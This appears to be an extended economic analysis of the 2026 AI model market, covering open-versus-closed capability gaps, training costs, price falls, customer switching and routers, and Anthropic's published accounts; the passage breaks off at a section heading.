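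Stating the gap in months can also hide a large difference in ability when the best closed models have just improved sharply. The usual method finds when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) did this in June 2026 with another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched what GPT-5.4 had achieved 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already had 60. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" and argues that any single number hides which abilities they have caught up on.

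### DeepSeek R1

The best-known case of a company catching up cheaply is R1, an open-weight model released by China's DeepSeek in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. According to Epoch AI, it rivalled o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, at a thirtieth of the cost. On 27 January, a week after the release, Nvidia lost 589 billion dollars of market value, the largest one-day loss of any company (Nicolas, 2026, *The moat is moot*). Investors seem to have concluded that if good models were this cheap to train, nobody would need so many chips.

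Grogan reaches a similar conclusion. He puts R1's training cost at under 6 million dollars and compares this with a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a frontier training run would cost 5 to 10 billion dollars by 2025 or 2026. He calls the gap a "structural refutation" of the idea that high training costs protect the leading companies.

The two figures measure different things. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, according to Epoch AI. At 2 dollars an hour, that is 5.6 million dollars, close to Grogan's figure. This sum leaves out staff, failed attempts, the experiments that led to the training method, and the later training that turned V3 into R1. Amodei's forecast was about models that would surpass the best available, while R1 matched a model that already existed. Still, V3 took far less computing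 than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used about eleven times as many GPU-hours, 30.84 million, on more powerful chips.

OpenAI moved ahead again within months. In Epoch AI's table, its o3 model of April 2025 has 147 points and DeepSeek's improved R1 of May has 142. DeepSeek's V3.2 almost reached o3's score in December. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) even claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. But it says that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, open models of summer 2026, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. So a level of capability can be valuable to customers long after it stops being the frontier, and R1's main weakness may have been that the frontier of January 2025 was not yet useful enough.

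The fear about chips was mistaken, at least for the next two years. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### Reaching the current frontier

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) suggests that most of this money does not pay for ever larger training runs. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later confirmed that this count includes reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. A reply on the same page points out that "most" leaves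 room for the largest models, such as the Fable series, to have used more.

By a rough calculation, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about 200 million dollars if a GPU performs about 10^18 useful operations an hour and rents for 2 dollars. That is 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. In the example of the price war, each company paid 10 billion dollars for its model, which is far too much for a single run of this size, though not for all the research behind a series of models.

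Kaplan's disclosure is good evidence for Grogan's view that enormous training runs are no longer necessary. It doesn't show that anyone with 200 million dollars can build a frontier model, because the developer must first know what to run. The Chinese news story *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to try many ideas, most of which fail.

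The trials are getting more expensive too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute their inventors needed. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. A company at the frontier has to pay for this research as well as for applying known methods, which is getting cheaper.

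Estimates of total spending include the cost of serving customers, so they give an upper limit on research spending. Anthropic's third-quarter spending corresponds to almost 40 billion dollars a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But more compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute at the end of 2025, yet Anthropic held the ECI record in November 2026.

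A company that wants to reach the frontier also has to work out where the next gains will come from. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. But o3 scored 149 on the ECI and GPT-4o scored 127, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining has since started improving again. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) describes figures in which OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small amount of text, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Still, a company that had copied only the reinforcement learning of 2024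 and 2025 would have missed the pretraining gains of 2026.

### How long a lead lasts

The table below lists models that set a record on the ECI and each one's lead, which is the time until another company released a model with an equal or higher score. All the scores but the last come from Epoch AI's data up to 19 May 2026.

| Record model | Company | Release | ECI | Time until a rival matched it |
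|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 56 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 14 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 14 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | more than 75 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | 174 | about a week |

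Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, by 5 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. Epoch AI changed the method behind the index on 4 November, so the last row may not be strictly comparable with the others. The margins in the earlier rows are also tiny, and many of these leads are really ties. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro are 1.1 points apart, while the margin of error around each score is about ten points wide.

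In the earlier example, a company whose model is worth 3 dollars more per million tokens had to stay ahead for six months to repay 10 billion dollars of training. A two-week lead would earn about 0.8 billion dollars, and an eight-week lead about 3 billion. Few models would repay their own research costs if each had to do so during its own lead.

Nicolas argues that this is the wrong test, because companies can keep an advantage even though each model soon becomes a commodity. He says open models need about four months to catch up, while Anthropic and OpenAI release a new model every eight weeks at the median. Customers who want the best model keep paying extra, but for a different model each time. As evidence, he notes that the price premium of closed over open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, grew during 2026.

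In the example, a company that always has the better model earns about 20 billion dollars a year above its machine costs, however often it replaces the model. Staying ahead is profitable as long as the research required costs less than that. The company's secrets don't have to last for years, as long as it finds new ones as fast as the old ones leak.

The comparison of release dates is weaker, since a company can release a slightly different model every week without advancing the frontier. The leaders stay ahead only if the frontier advances at least as fast as the followers do, which it has so far. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and the open-weight lag did not shrink. If progress at the frontier stalled, followers who kept up their present pace would catch up in about four months, no matter how many models the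 leaders released.

Nicolas's evidence is about the gap between closed and open models, but the leading companies also compete with each other. Anthropic and OpenAI can both stay four months ahead of the open models and still undercut each other on price, unless one is clearly better or both are short of computing capacity.

The leaders also cannot increase their research spending threefold or fourfold a year forever. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, which let their compute grow faster than the world's total. Once they use most of it, their growth in compute will depend on how fast the world builds more.

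### Research done by AI

A company could keep its lead if that lead made its own research faster. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports that METR attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself. If so, the company with the best model may be able to use it to build the next one before anyone else can.

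Tadepalli thinks that AI's true share of the speed-up is less than half. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling both doubles the pace, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and compute 1.37. If AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, so part of the speed-up that METR credits to AI comes from the extra compute. If he is right, a lead in research depends on money as well as on having the best model, so a rich rival can buy part of it.

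The blogger nostalgebraist, in posts collected in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI's help with research explains the acceleration at all. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models and long before AI agents could help much with research. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. That would count against the view that a lead in AI helps a company extend its lead, since Anthropic would have caught up about a year after a major new method put OpenAI ahead.

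How much the lead widens depends on how much AI speeds up AI development and on which developers get the speedup. If open-weight developers are four months behind and AI doubles only the leaders' pace, after a year the leaders would be 16 months ahead, measured in months of work at the followers' speed. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering 1.6-fold but overall progress only 1.15- or 1.2-fold. At 1.2-fold, the lead would grow from 4 months to 6.4 over the same year. If the followers' pace doubled too, they could do the four months of work that had separated them from the leaders in two months.

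Followers can buy much of this help from model companies. A Chinese laboratory can use its own models or a competitor's for coding and experiments, although the leaders may keep their strongest models to themselves for a while. The effect also seems to have still been limited in the summer of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research took about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July. The open-weight lag grew from three months to four between the two estimates, but a change that small could have many causes. Among the leaders, OpenAI tied Anthropic's November record in about a week, which is hard to reconcile with a lead that is already compounding.

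### Limits on chips in China

The United States might also lengthen the lead over open-weight models by restricting Chinese developers' access to chips. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Until then Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips abroad. Their domestic alternatives are limited. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

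The final training run is unlikely to be the obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. On the same rough assumption as before, 8,000 GPUs could do that in a month. DeepSeek trained V3 on weaker chips because export controls had cut off its access to the best ones. Barnett's study of innovations concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

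Research and serving customers take far more machines than a single training run. The Business Times (2026) reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all remote access. If every Chinese developer slowed down that much, the newest open model would be about six months old on average instead of three, and the lag would grow from roughly four months to seven. This estimate relies on the expectations of one company, which has an interest in how officials judge the rule.

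Such a slowdown would matter well beyond China, because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. In Epoch AI's data up to May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has the highest score of any open-weight model, 151.6, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 140.8. The rule could hold back the next open model, but people could keep using, adapting and distilling the weights they had already downloaded.

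## Do customers switch models, and have prices fallen to cost?

Premise 2 is that customers can change models easily, so competition pushes prices down to marginal cost. Testing the claim about prices takes some care because "the price of AI" can mean the price of matching last year's quality, the price of today's best model, or the average amount customers pay per token, and these have moved very differently. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, noted in October that no token price captures all activity, though several public indexes had fallen sharply.

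### The price of a fixed level of ability

AI of a given quality has become much cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), published by Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level science. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on it for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents.

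Benchmarks may overstate the fall in prices, because small models distilled from larger ones do unusually well on them and tend to be more brittle elsewhere, as Epoch AI has acknowledged. The pace also depends heavily on the score chosen. An earlier Epoch AI study found that prices fell from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

Even if the figure is accurate, it is weak evidence for premise 2, because a price can fall 13-fold without changing the seller's margin if the cost of running the model also falls 13-fold. Competition from open-weight models may not be the cause of the fall either. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) points out that the leading companies are also making each level of performance cheaper, as with Luna, and concludes that open models threaten them less than they appear to.

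Few customers experience a 13-fold fall in price, since that would mean switching to the cheapest adequate model every time a new one appears. For *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and matched them with benchmark scores. A customer who stayed with the same model saw its price fall by about 10 percent a year, while prices at constant quality fell by about 52 percent a year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use many more tokens. The 52 percent estimate also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly rate by two thirds, though it barely changed the ranking of the models.

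### The price of the best model

List prices for the most capable models have not fallen. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of March 2026 cost 2.50 dollars per million input tokens and 15 per million output tokens, according to a stored copy of OpenAI's *API Pricing*. Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 cost twice as much in April. Noqta's *OpenAI Cuts GPT-5.6 API Prices by Up to 80%* (2026) gives the same price, 5 and 30 dollars, for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the next model.

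| List price, dollars per million tokens | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before 30 July 2026 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from 30 July | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.50 | 15.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, from 30 July | 2.00 | 12.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 10.00 | 50.00 |

Anthropic cut the price of its Opus line by 67 percent in late 2025, according to the research firm YipitData, but it then introduced the more capable Fable line at twice the new Opus price.

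Companies that sell closed models rarely change the price of a model already on sale. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded the list prices of 421 paid models daily for the 90 days to 19 November. It counted 732 changes, 97 percent of them on open-weight models. Almost half of the open-weight models changed price, compared with 6 percent of the closed ones. Anyone with enough GPUs can host an open-weight model and undercut the other hosts, while a closed model usually has one price list.

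The average price customers pay can fall even when list prices for input and output stay the same. On 1 September Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 at its usual prices of 10 dollars per million input tokens and 50 dollars per million output tokens, but cut the price of input already stored on its servers from 1.00 to 0.25 dollars per million tokens, according to Forkast (2026). For agents that read 300 tokens for every one they write, as those of Nishball and colleagues did, with 90 percent of the input stored, the average price falls from 2.06 to 1.39 dollars per million tokens, or by about a third, excluding any storage fee.

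Later in the autumn, competition between the leading developers may have started to lower frontier list prices too. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI halved the price of GPT-6, that Anthropic cut the price of Opus 5.5, and that Anthropic, in its own filing, estimated the effect of price cuts on its revenue growth at about 600 million dollars. The page consists of AI-written summaries of a TechCrunch article, so the details could be wrong.

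### Luna and the shift to cheaper models

In October, the investor Tunguz (2026) asked in *A Change in AI Strategy* whether models had just become a commodity. His evidence included a price cut of more than 80 percent for Luna, "to win share", and a fall in frontier models' share of tokens from 53 percent to the mid-40s.

OpenAI cut Luna's price by exactly 80 percent on 30 July, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Terra, the middle model, became 20 percent cheaper, and Sol's price did not change. Tunguz's account leaves out that Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model, had launched at about five times the price of GPT-5.4 nano. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* says that Luna roughly corresponds to the "nano" tier of earlier models, so the cut returned that tier to almost exactly its old price. Customers still gained, since Luna is a much better model than nano was.

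OpenAI credits greater efficiency for the cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put more pressure on the company. The gains that OpenAI quantifies, a 20 percent lower cost of serving and over 15 percent more efficient token generation, would together reduce costs by about 30 percent, far less than the 80 percent price cut. If OpenAI still covers its machine costs at the new price, and those costs fell by 30 percent, the old price was at least 3.5 times the cost at the time. On those assumptions, Luna's price was well above marginal cost for a few weeks. OpenAI doesn't publish the costs needed to tell how close it is now.

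Tunguz took the figures on frontier models from *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) by Ramp, which manages company spending and can see what many American businesses pay for AI. Opus, Fable and Sol had 45 percent of tokens in early September, down from a peak of 53 percent in August but still more than at the start of July. Some businesses told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the default for all staff. The average price paid per million tokens had fallen 41 percent, from $1.15 in March to $0.68, partly because of price cuts and partly because customers chose cheaper models.

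Frontier models kept most of the spending, with 67.7 percent in September and 69.5 percent in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026). The top 1 percent of businesses spent a median of 10,200 dollars per employee in October. Tunguz had cited a fall to 7,205 dollars in August, which Ramp thought might partly be a summer lull. Still, total AI spending rose by only 1.65 percent in October, while the average price fell by 21 percent in a month.

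### How buyers respond to lower prices

Price elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1 percent. At an elasticity of 1, a small price cut leaves the industry's revenue unchanged. Below 1, revenue falls because the extra sales do not make up for the lower price.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful estimate of how customers respond to price. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and Microsoft Azure records of how much each firm used each model. Better models cost more and also sell more, so comparing cheap models with expensive ones would be misleading. The paper instead compares companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices, controlling for each host's general appeal and each model's popularity on a given day. The estimated elasticity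 is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22. At that rate, a host that halves its price sells about 2.2 times as many tokens and earns 8 percent more revenue.

The estimate is surprisingly low for a commodity. Prices for the same model varied widely between hosts, although the hosts run identical weights and in Bertrand's model the cheapest would take every customer. Speed explains some of the difference, since the fastest hosts delivered tokens more than five times as quickly as the slowest. OpenRouter's software, which chooses the host for many customers, also considers factors besides price. Demirer and colleagues note that demand for AI as a whole must respond less to price than demand for one host, because a host that cuts its price can take customers from other hosts. They conclude that lower prices probably do not raise total spending in the short run but may over several years.

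OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity was 5.5 for the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 for the third and 1.2 for the fourth up to 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The measure compares changes in total use with changes in average price, so it also picks up the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. The biggest change was the spread of agents, which accounted for 19 percent of tokens in December 2025 and 79 percent in November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Much of the 5.5 therefore probably reflects new uses rather than a response to price. The latest four-week comparison is more worrying for sellers, because customers used 39 percent more tokens and spent about the same.

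Over the year OpenRouter's paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending 8.4-fold, so the average price fell by 84 percent. Part of that fall came from changes in use rather than price cuts. Open-weight models went from 31 to 78 percent of tokens, and agents get the discount on stored tokens for most of their input. The price per million tokens fell from $1.00 in early January to $0.12 in November for developers' agents, and from $0.82 to $0.41 for use that looked like a person typing.

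### How fast users move to a new release

Users leave individual models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, which gives software developers access to many models through one gateway. A model's half-life there was six weeks, and most traffic ran on models less than two months old. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten leading models of December 2025 had about 60 percent of OpenRouter's usage, and that none of the ten had existed in February.

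However, customers who change models often stay with the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely fell. Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model from xAI, took a large share within a week in August 2025 without visibly reducing the use of its rivals. It was free in one popular coding application, so it may have attracted new use rather than taken customers from rivals. A six-week half-life is therefore compatible with customers staying loyal to one company and moving to its latest model.

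User loyalty also varies between models. Tunguz (2025), using OpenRouter's figures, reported that most models lose 60 to 70 percent of their users within a month. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 40 to 50 percent, while GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek R1 kept only 25 to 35 percent. Shifts between companies are slower but still large. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in April 2026 among businesses that use Ramp, with adoption of 34.4 percent against 32.3 percent. By October the figures were 44.8 and 40.6 percent.

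In the same October figures, only 56.8 percent of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 percent, or half of all paying businesses, must have paid both companies. Having two suppliers makes it easier to shift work between them, but businesses don't necessarily treat them as interchangeable. On Azure, the share of firms using several models in a month rose from about 25 to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, yet most of these firms ran more than 90 percent of their use through one model. Demirer and colleagues read this as experimentation. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models in those years, and agents that hand work from one model to another have spread since, so this reliance on one model may well have weakened.

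### Routers

A router is software that connects an application to the companies that sell models. The application sends every request in one format, and the router translates it for whichever seller it chooses. A developer who uses a router may need to change only one line of settings to switch models, rather than write a separate connection for each seller, track different price lists and handle each seller's outages.

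The simplest routers choose among hosts of the same model by price or speed, and switch to another when one fails. OpenRouter does this and charges a 5.5 percent fee when customers buy credit. Other routers choose a model for each request, using a small, cheap model to judge whether the request is easy or hard. Tunguz mentions one such model that costs $0.04 per million input tokens. OpenAI recommends using Sol to plan a change to a program and Luna to write and test the code.

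If a router sends 80 percent of input tokens to Luna at 0.20 dollars per million and the other 20 percent to Sol at 5 dollars, the average price is 1.16 dollars per million, or 1.20 including the tokens the router itself reads. Sol handles only a fifth of the tokens but still collects 86 percent of what the customer pays for the two models. This may be why frontier models can lose token share quickly and still take most of the spending. But the customer's total bill is about three quarters lower than with Sol alone, so the model companies depend on customers giving their agents much more work.

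Routers still handle a small part of the market. Asplund (2026) estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's annualised revenue was 140 million dollars in July. At a fee of 5.5 percent, that implies customers spend about 2.5 billion dollars a year through it, compared with annualised revenue of 50 billion at OpenAI alone. OpenRouter's customers chose a service for comparing models, so they are probably more willing to switch than most customers.

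### What makes switching expensive

The router saves a team the work of connecting to another model, but the team still has to find out whether it can trust that model. A team writes its instructions to suit the way one model behaves and builds tests that catch that model's usual mistakes. Another model may ignore an instruction the old one followed, or make mistakes the tests don't cover. The company's security staff and lawyers also have to approve where the new seller stores data and for how long. A contract may offer a discount for promising to spend a certain amount, and the customer would lose that discount by moving work elsewhere.

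Switching models in the middle of a task can also cost money, because a model company can discount stored text only if its own model has processed it. The average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens in October. Fable 5.1 charges about 2 cents to read that much text if it is in storage and 86 cents if it is not. If an agent hands the work to Luna for a while, the customer pays about 2 cents for Luna to read everything, but may have to pay the 86 cents when the agent returns to Fable if the stored copy has expired. Routers therefore save the most money when they divide work into separate pieces instead of passing one long conversation back and forth.

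Most of these costs are fixed, so companies with larger bills recover them faster. Suppose new prompts, tests and approvals cost 40,000 dollars in staff time, and the new model cuts the bill by 30 percent. A company that pays 10,000 dollars a month needs more than thirteen months to recover the cost, and several newer models will be available by then. A company that pays 1 million dollars a month recovers it in four days. A large company usually has more prompts to rewrite, but rarely a hundred times as many. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers, so much of that revenue comes from buyers with a strong reason to switch.

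### The data flywheel

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a model company might use switching costs to keep customers. In its theory, the "data flywheel" is the customer's learning. An application company (the "deployer") that adapts and runs a model learns its strengths and how it fails, so adapting the same family of models is cheaper the next time. The model's quality stays fixed, whereas "data flywheel" often means that more users generate more data, which makes the model better.

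The theory has two periods. In the first, an established model company sets its fee and decides how open to be, which covers everything from documentation to downloadable weights. The application company decides how much effort to spend adapting the model. In the second, a rival model arrives, and the application company either stays or switches. Openness helps the established company at first because it makes the model easier to adapt and encourages use. But some of the published tools also work with the rival's model, so openness makes it easier to leave.

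Suppose a legal research service has fitted its checks to one company's model. Adapting them to that company's next model would cost 20,000 dollars, because the staff know the quirks of its models, while adapting them to a rival's model would cost 40,000. The rival must then offer something worth more than 20,000 dollars to win the service over. If the staff could apply most of what they had learned to any model, adapting to the rival's might cost only 25,000, and the current supplier's advantage would fall to 5,000.

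The established company's best strategy depends on how much the customer learns. If the customer learns little, keeping it would be too expensive, so the company charges a high fee, opens everything to increase early use, and lets the customer leave ("Harvest"). If the customer learns more, the company still charges a high fee but restricts openness to make the rival harder to adopt ("Defend"). If the customer learns even more, its experience is enough to hold it, so the company charges a low fee and becomes more open again, though not fully ("Dominate"). If the law then required full openness, the company could no longer keep the customer and would go back to a high fee. Application companies might then adapt less than before, which Xu and colleagues call the "openness trap" when the loss exceeds the later gain from easier switching. The trap can disappear if customers can take their experience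 with them to another model.

Under the theory, Luna's price cut could be an investment in customers' habits rather than a sign that competition has driven the price to cost. But that strategy is profitable only if learning is strong, and users who abandon most models within a month cannot have learned much that keeps them from switching. High fees and closed weights at the frontier look more like Defend. Xu and colleagues do not measure how strong learning is in real companies, so the theory cannot show which description fits.

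### Where quality still commands a premium

If models were a commodity, buyers would pay about the same for a token whichever model produced it. Comparing shares of tokens with shares of spending shows how far the market is from that.

| Data | More expensive group | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Price relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | closed models | 22% | nearly 75% | about 10 times |
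| Vercel, July 2026 | closed models | 64% | about 91% | about 6 times |
| Ramp, September 2026 | frontier models | 45% | 68% | about 2.6 times |

The last column is calculated from the shares and is only a rough guide, because the groups differ, as do the amounts of stored text and output. Vercel's figures come from its own report on its gateway (Vercel, 2026) and show customers moving in opposite directions in May. DeepSeek's share of tokens jumped from under 1 percent to 17 percent while its share of spending stayed near 1 percent. Anthropic's share of spending rose from 61 to 65 percent, and customers paid almost 20 percent more per token than in April. Vercel also reports that open-weight models' share of spending more than doubled in July, from under 4 percent to nearly 9 percent.

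Demirer and colleagues found that in 2025 open models cost about 87 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. But open models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens at the end of that year. Either benchmarks miss qualities that customers care about, or customers distrust open models for reasons such as privacy and support. OpenRouter's users have since moved to open models in large numbers. However, Ramp found in September that only 6.4 percent of businesses that pay for AI used routing platforms, a figure it treats as an upper estimate for the use of open models.

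Paying more for a better model can be rational because customers care about the cost of finished work rather than the price of tokens. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) calculates the cost of a completed task as the cost of one attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts, which is 1/p for a model that succeeds with probability p. By this formula, a model at a quarter of the price that needs three attempts costs three quarters as much as one that succeeds the first time, although PitchBook says it is not cheaper. The savings on tokens from needing fewer attempts rarely justify the premium alone. PitchBook's typical task uses 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens, so at list prices one attempt costs about 3 cents on Luna and 1.20 dollars on Fable 5.1. About forty attempts on Luna therefore cost as much as one on Fable 5.1.

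Fable can be cheaper than Luna when a person has to check the work. If an engineer spends 5 dollars' worth of time checking each attempt, and Fable succeeds 90 percent of the time and Luna 50 percent, a finished task costs 6.89 dollars with Fable and 10.05 with Luna. If a program can check the answer at no cost, Luna is much cheaper. PitchBook adds that a model that misreads a task once will probably misread it again, which favours the better model further.

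The price of a model's tokens should be closest to cost where its work is easy to check or mistakes matter little. In 2025 OpenRouter users chose much weaker models for translation than for programming, and paid an average of 0.17 dollars per million input tokens for translation. Better models have earned the most from programming, and Kharazian found that engineering teams still made up 72 percent of the business spending that Ramp could classify in October. But their spending had fallen since the summer, while customer support had grown from 0.8 to 13.3 percent of the total since June. Kharazian expects support teams to choose fast, cheap models. If most new demand comes from such work, the average price will keep falling even if programmers still pay a premium for the best model.

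## What model companies earn and what they pay for computing

Many customers still pay a premium for the best models. How much of that premium the model companies keep depends on their costs, and compute is by far the largest. Outsiders could only estimate those costs until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus for selling its shares to the public. It added third-quarter results on 2 November. OpenAI is still preparing to go public, but a journalist obtained its audited accounts for 2025, and newspapers have reported some of the figures it gives investors.

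### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue was 17.0 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, up from 11.6 billion in the second and 1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Its compute and infrastructure cost 9.9 billion dollars that quarter, according to Sacra's profile, *Anthropic*. The first-quarter figures below are half-year totals minus the second quarter. The half-year total for compute comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The 2025 figures come from Reuters reports that Peterson collected.

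| Billions of dollars | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 0.63 | below −8 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 | −1.7 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 | 1.0 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 | −0.6 |

Anthropic calls its ratio of revenue to compute spending "compute efficiency" (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The third-quarter ratio of 1.72 means that 58 cents of each revenue dollar went on compute, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. Between those quarters, revenue grew by $5.4 billion and compute spending by $4.3 billion, so compute took 80 cents of each additional dollar, compared with 32 cents between the first and second quarters.

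Anthropic went from an operating profit of 974 million dollars to an operating loss of 567 million in the third quarter. That swing is a poor guide to the business of selling models, because the third quarter's costs include 2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out charitable contributions and pay in shares. It rose from about 2.2 to 2.5 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*. But it fell from 19 to 15 percent of revenue. The adjusted figure slightly overstates the company's performance, since giving shares to staff dilutes the other owners' stakes even though it uses no cash.

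Anthropic's operations also brought in cash, 3.9 billion dollars in the first half of the year (24 percent of revenue) and 2.7 billion in the third quarter (16 percent). The company has so far needed very little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz points out that when it first filed, it had raised 141 billion dollars from them and still had 131 billion.

### What the 58 cents pay for

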